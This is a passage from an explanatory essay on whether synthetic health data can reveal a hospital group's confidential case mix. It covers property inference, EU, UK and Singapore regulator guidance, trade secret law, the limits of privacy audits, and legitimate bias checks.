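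With query access, a limit of 500 rows per request achieves little if a customer can make 20 requests or combine files with other customers. Query access also makes small groups easier to study. A 500-row file would contain about five patients with a condition that affects 1% of admissions, but if the service lets customers request a condition, one could ask for 10,000 such patients. As with prompts, those samples would not show how common the condition was.

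Repeated queries can also reveal groups that the owner never thought to protect. In *When Privacy Isn't Synthetic*, Mustaquim, Kotal and Yi (2025) draw many samples from a generator, group similar records into clusters and pick the most central record in each. They measure the attack's success by the share of these central records that lie within a set distance of a real one, so their results concern individuals. But a rival could also count the samples in each cluster to estimate how common each type of patient is, without deciding in advance what to look for.

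Some vendors also leak information through the privacy score they give customers for each synthetic dataset, because they calculate it directly from the real records. Ganev and De Cristofaro describe an attack, ReconSyn, that uses these scores to reconstruct training records.

Someone who has the model's weights can bypass any change made during sampling. With models such as CTGAN, they may also find the proportions in the training data stored as numbers. It is unclear how much else the weights reveal about proportions, because among the attacks Ganev and De Cristofaro list, those with access to the weights all test for individual records.

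Who receives the data also matters. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), warns in *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?* that an owner who publishes data loses control of it and can rarely retract it. An owner who releases data only to a defined group can use contracts and access controls, and may be able to include more detail. The ICO is writing about the risk of identifying people, but the same reasoning applies to a case mix. The hospital group should therefore prefer giving one company a fixed file to offering a public download, and should not release the weights.

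### Why a small file helps only a little

Publishing fewer rows does little to hide a common property. Even with 100 rows, the standard error for a share of 18% is 3.8 percentage points. About 120 rows are enough to distinguish the hospital group's 18% from the national 8% with a 5% risk of error in either direction. To raise the standard error to 10 points, the group would have to publish only about 15 rows, too few to train a useful predictor.

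Luo and colleagues tested this on the Adult census table, using 200 rows generated by each TabDDPM model. They varied the share of white people among high earners in the training data from 10% to 90%. Their estimates of that share were off by 3.9 percentage points on average, with errors ranging from 1.1 to 6.4. Always guessing 50% would have been off by 24 points on average.

A small file reveals less about small groups, because it may contain no examples of them. It also makes indirect calculations less precise. The estimate of joint replacements from patients' ages has a standard error of about 1.2 points with 10,000 rows and 5.5 points with 500.

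### When a statistic is personal data

Data protection law covers a dataset statistic only if the statistic reveals something about an identifiable person. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, sets out a two-part test in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). Data is anonymous if it doesn't relate to a person, or if it does but nobody can identify that person by means they are reasonably likely to use. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) doesn't apply to anonymous data. The EDPB adopted the draft on 7 July 2026, and a guide by the law firm Lewis Silkin, *Schrodinger's data* (2026), gives 30 October as the deadline for comments.

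Totals and averages can be personal data. In one of the EDPB's examples, a company publishes the total it pays its engineers, €550,000 a year. An internal report shows that there are six engineers and that five of them form a team that is paid €480,000. Anyone with both documents can work out that the sixth earns €70,000.

An inference counts against anonymity only if it concerns an identifiable person, could affect that person's rights or interests, and depends on the released data. It doesn't count if someone could have made it from general knowledge or from data about the population at large. The EDPB suggests checking this by producing the data twice, with and without the person's record. If the inference works equally well both times, it doesn't come from that record.

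This is close to Dwork's test, and the hospital group's case mix easily passes it. The share of joint replacements is therefore very unlikely to be personal data, even if the group wants to hide it.

The answer is less clear when almost everyone in a dataset has the property. In another example from the EDPB, a manager learns that every member of a team answered an anonymous survey and that nobody rated the company's culture above 3 out of 5, so the manager knows that each of them is critical of it. The 95% HIV rate at the specialist clinic would pass the comparison with and without Anna's record, but the EDPB also warns about inferences drawn when most of the records that could belong to a person share the same value. The clinic would be wise to treat the 95% figure as personal data.

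Data protection law applies to making the synthetic file even if the file is anonymous. The group has to train the generator on real patient records, and the EDPB says this requires a legal basis, plus a specific exemption for sensitive data such as health records.

Guidance in the UK also focuses on individuals. In *Synthetic data*, the ICO says that synthetic data is anonymous only if people cannot infer the original personal information from it. It suggests removing outliers or using differential privacy, but neither hides the proportion of records that share a common trait. The ICO's anonymisation guidance lists industrial spies among the intruders a data owner should consider, but the owner is expected to assess whether they could identify a patient, not whether they could learn the case mix. This guidance is under review after the law changed in 2025.

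According to CPRD (2023), a UK service that supplies health records for research, regulators in the EU and UK start from a stricter position. They presume that a model trained on personal data and its output both count as personal data unless someone can show that the anonymisation works.

Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) takes a slightly more relaxed view in its *Proposed Guide on Synthetic Data Generation*. It accepts that synthetic data may not be personal data on its own, but recommends contracts and technical controls because people might still be identifiable. Privacy World's *Singapore Unveils Guide on Synthetic Data Generation* (2024) reports that the guide defines privacy-enhancing technologies as tools for gaining insights from data without revealing personal or commercially sensitive information. GovInsider's *More disclosure, more opportunity?* reports that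 the PDPC has updated its synthetic data guide.

The PDPC applied its approach to a project by the company Kajima in 2025. The safeguards included using less detailed training data, deleting synthetic records that were too similar to real ones, and sharing the file only with selected researchers (PDPC, 2025). The PDPC concluded that the synthetic data would generally not be personal data.

Of these safeguards, only limiting who received the file would do much to protect a case mix. For example, if a similarity filter deleted 5% of the hospital group's synthetic rows, the share of joint replacements could change from 18% to anywhere between 13.7% and 18.9%, but it would probably change much less.

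### Trade secrets and contracts

A case mix that isn't personal data may still be a trade secret. The EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive protects information if it is not generally known or readily accessible to people in the field, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The information doesn't have to concern a person, so the proportions in a case mix can qualify.

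However, publishing an accurate synthetic file could destroy that protection. Once anyone can download the file and count the joint replacements, the share is hard to describe as secret, and the group would struggle to show that it took reasonable steps to protect it. The directive also allows people to discover a secret by studying or testing a product that is public or that they lawfully possess, unless they have a valid duty not to. US federal law also permits reverse engineering. A court might treat counting the rows of a lawfully obtained file the same way.

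A contract can impose a duty that the company would not otherwise have. The group could forbid the company to estimate the share of joint replacements, combine the file with other sources to do so, or pass the file on. Such a contract does much less to make the data anonymous. The EDPB says that owners should not treat a contractual ban on identifying people like a legal prohibition, and should use contracts only to support technical measures.

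Contracts are also hard to enforce, because someone who counts rows on their own computer leaves no evidence. If a competitor learned the figure and published it, the group might win damages but could not make it secret again. A contract therefore suits a recipient that the group already trusts and that has something to lose.

### What privacy audits measure

Researchers argued repeatedly in 2025 and 2026 that synthetic data is not private just because it is synthetic. Zhao and colleagues surveyed papers from three major machine-learning conferences. Many of the papers that used synthetic data mentioned privacy, but at one conference in 2025 only a small minority of those mentioning it supported the point with a formal guarantee or a simulated attack. Some vendors cite the security certificates SOC 2 and ISO 27001, which cover how a company handles data but not what outsiders can infer from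 its output. Zhao and colleagues also criticise US laws, including one passed in Utah in 2024, that classify synthetic data as non-personal if it lacks direct identifiers.

Ganev and De Cristofaro report that half of the leading vendors rely entirely on similarity tests. One common test measures how far each synthetic record is from the nearest training record, then does the same for real records that the owner kept out of training. The synthetic data passes if its closest records are no closer to the training data than those held-out records are. A fresh random sample of the hospital group's patients would usually pass this test, even though releasing it would expose their records and the case mix.

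Ganev and De Cristofaro recommend testing the model with attacks instead. These attacks look for signs that the model isolates one person's record, or try to infer whether a record was in the training data, guess someone's missing details, or reconstruct whole records. All of them concern individuals. The researchers deliberately leave out statistical inferences because good synthetic data should preserve the original's statistics. They also favour differential privacy, which is designed to keep those statistics accurate. The hospital group could therefore follow all their advice and still reveal its case mix.

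*De-identification techniques and Evaluation of Privacy in Synthetic Data*, from the Australian health research centre Digital Health CRC, distinguishes between learning valid patterns about a population, which is legitimate, and learning something new about a person in the training data, which violates privacy. This distinction is reasonable in an audit of anonymity, but a hospital's case mix fits neither category, so a data owner who relies on the distinction could overlook it.

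Zhao and colleagues propose that anyone who makes a privacy claim should name the threat, state which risks the claim covers and which it doesn't, and provide evidence. This standard could be adapted to cover the disclosure of training-data statistics. For example, the hospital group might claim that a rival with the synthetic file and the annual report could not estimate the group's share of joint replacements to within 5 percentage points.

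Unlike an outsider, the group knows the true share, so it can test this claim before releasing anything. It would count the joint replacements in the file, repeat the calculation with every relevant public total, and compare each estimate with 18%. If the best estimate was 15%, the claim would be false, because the rival's error would fall from 10 points with the national figure to 3 points with the file. The group should also retrain the generator several times, since the estimate from a single model might be far from 18% by chance.

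### When the same inference is useful

A recipient may have legitimate reasons to infer the same statistics. Luo and colleagues skewed their training data to show how a dishonest supplier could bias a customer's classifier without making it much less accurate. When the classifier predicted whether a face was attractive, accuracy fell by only 2.6%, but the gap between predictions for men and women grew by about 30 percentage points. A customer who checked only accuracy would probably miss the bias.

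Luo and colleagues suggest that customers use property inference to check for such bias. The customer has to count men and women separately within each label, because a file with equal numbers of men and women can still have 80% of the men labeled attractive and only 20% of the women. An imbalance needs an explanation but doesn't prove manipulation, since it could be a real pattern in the population or an error by the generator.

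Customers can use the same counts to check a supplier's claims. If a supplier says that 40% of its patients are women but only 12% of the synthetic patients are, either the claim is wrong or the generator has distorted the data badly, and the customer has grounds to complain in both cases. A match is much weaker evidence, because the supplier could have adjusted the samples to fit its claim. Outsiders can also look for imbalances in the training data of public models, but for image generators they first have to account for the effects of prompts and guidance.

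An owner who hides proportions makes some of these checks impossible. If the hospital group balanced the sexes in its file, the company could see that its own training data was balanced, but could not tell whether the real records had included enough women to learn from. The synthetic records of women might all derive from a small number of real ones.

The case for openness is strongest when a hidden imbalance could harm people. The ICO advises anyone who generates synthetic data to make sure it is representative, and to assess and reduce bias if the data will inform decisions with legal or health consequences. The hospital group should therefore tell the company the age, sex and ethnicity of the patients whose records the file is based on, even if it would prefer not to. It has a better case for keeping the share of joint replacements secret, because the company mainly needs to know that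 there were enough of these patients for reliable predictions.

A minimum number or a range would often be enough. If the group reported at least 3,000 joint replacements out of 40,000 admissions, a rival would learn only that the share is 7.5% or more, which is unsurprising when the national figure is 8%. An independent auditor with access to the real records could confirm such a statement under a confidentiality agreement, which would give the company better evidence than counting synthetic patients. If the group refused even that, the company would have good reason not to use the data in a tool that affects patients' care.
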